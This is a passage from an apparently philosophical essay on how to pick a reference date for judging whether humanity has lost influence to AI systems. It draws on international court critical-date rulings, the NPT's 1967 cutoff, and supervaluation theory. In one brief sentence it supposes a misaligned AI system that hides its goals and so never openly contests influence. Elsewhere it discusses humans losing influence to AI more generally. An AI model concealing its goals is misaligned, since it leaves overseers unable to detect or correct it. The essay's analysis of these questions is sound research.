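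He also considers joint ownership, under which everybody has an equal say over everything. This requires no date for dividing things up. However, people can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, so they would need the community's permission for almost everything and, in effect, would not own themselves. If eight billion people jointly owned a galaxy, settlers would need their permission to build a house, and getting it could take a long time.

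Whether AI systems count matters more than the date does. Suppose they outnumber people ten to one. Humanity's fair share of all influence is then about 91 per cent if each AI system counts for a hundredth of a person, but 50 per cent if each counts for a tenth. Under the higher weighting, humans who still held 80 per cent at crystallisation would have too much. Choosing a date cannot settle how much an AI system should count, because that depends on whether it has interests and how important they are.

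### How law picks dates

Courts and treaty drafters often need a date even though nothing makes one day uniquely correct. When two states claim the same territory, international courts set a critical date, usually the day the dispute took definite form. After that date, a state cannot strengthen its claim by planting flags or building lighthouses. In a 2002 case between Indonesia and Malaysia over two small islands, the International Court of Justice explained that later acts count only if they are a normal continuation of earlier ones and are not meant to improve the state's legal position.

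The Court's 2008 judgment on Pedra Branca, an island that both Malaysia and Singapore claimed, shows how specific the reasons for choosing a date can be. The Court set the critical date at 14 February 1980, when Singapore protested against a Malaysian map that showed the island as Malaysia's. For two smaller features nearby, it used 6 February 1993, when Singapore first claimed them in talks between the two governments. Both dates mark events that each side could identify.

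States do argue over critical dates. When France and the United Kingdom disputed the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the English Channel, France proposed a date in 1839 and the United Kingdom one in 1950. The International Court of Justice found in 1953 that the sovereignty dispute had begun only in the 1880s, but it also considered later conduct, except for acts meant to improve a party's position. The exact date mattered less than the rule's purpose, which was to exclude such acts.

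However, a critical date only limits the evidence in a dispute over an island, and the court still needs rules about title to decide who owns the island. The equivalent for influence would be the day when governments and AI developers first openly disputed how to share it. That could work for claims among people, but a misaligned system that hides its goals never makes an open claim, so there may be no protest to date the dispute from.

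Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, members' obligations depend on a cutoff date. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, when it was already too late for a country to qualify by rushing to test a bomb.

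The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, 1 January 1967, does not need to be justified to the day. China, the fifth country to test a nuclear device, did so on 16 October 1964, and India, the sixth, on 18 May 1974. Any cut-off from the day after China's test to the day of India's, a range of more than nine years, would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states, although the drafters could not have known in 1968 when the sixth test would come.

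This defends the exact day, but not the decision to favour countries that already had the bomb. India has never joined the treaty and has long called it discriminatory. Moving the cut-off to 1966 or 1970 would not have answered that objection. Supporters can instead argue that the five nuclear powers would not have given up their weapons in 1968, that a world with thirty nuclear powers would have been more dangerous, and that the treaty commits its members to negotiate towards disarmament. Likewise, if humanity's share hardly changed over a long period, the exact reference date within that period would be unimportant, but this would not show that the share was fair.

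### Whether a reasoned range is enough

A reference date can therefore be arbitrary in two ways. There may be good reasons for a range of dates but not for the exact day within it, or there may be no good reason for the range either. The first is usually harmless. For a baseline from before transformative AI, the range covers many decades and humanity's total share is 100 per cent throughout, so the choice of day doesn't affect that total.

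The range for deployment is more of a problem. In the invented example, humanity's baseline is 98 per cent if measured from the systems' first AI research and 95 per cent if measured from general release. General release is easier for outsiders to observe, but measuring from it misses losses inside the laboratory.

Philosophers have a method for vague words that would suit this case. On the theory of supervaluation, "he is bald" is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Applied to the range for deployment, the method gives three results:

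- **Final share below 95 per cent:** humanity has lost influence.
- **Final share of 98 per cent or more:** it has not.
- **Anything in between:** there is no definite answer.

The final share of 80 per cent is well below the baseline range of 95 to 98 per cent, so humans have lost between 15 and 18 percentage points of influence. Choosing a single date would make the figure look more precise without adding information. A final share of 96 per cent would fall within the range, leaving open whether humans had lost influence. Reporting that uncertainty would be more honest than letting the verdict depend on the choice between two product milestones.

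A range of reference dates is wide enough if it includes every date that serves the same purpose about equally well. It should not stretch from 1990 to crystallisation merely because people disagree about which date to use. Someone who measures from 1990 wants to count every loss to AI, and someone who measures from deployment wants to know whether strategy-stealing worked. They want to answer different questions, so neither could simply switch to the other's date the way a driver switches to the local side of the road.

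Dividing influence is harder than judging a loss, because an authority that hands out claims must give each party an exact share, not "between 2 and 5 per cent". To do that it has to pick a date, and the parties will prefer different ones. The choice may matter a lot even between dates that are close together. Anthropic's share price, for example, rose by about a third in a single week.

The authority could agree with the parties on a range of past dates, then either draw a day by lot or use each party's average share over the whole range. Both methods give each party the same expected share, so nobody gains by arguing for a particular day. Averaging also removes the randomness. But the parties would still argue about where the range should begin and end.
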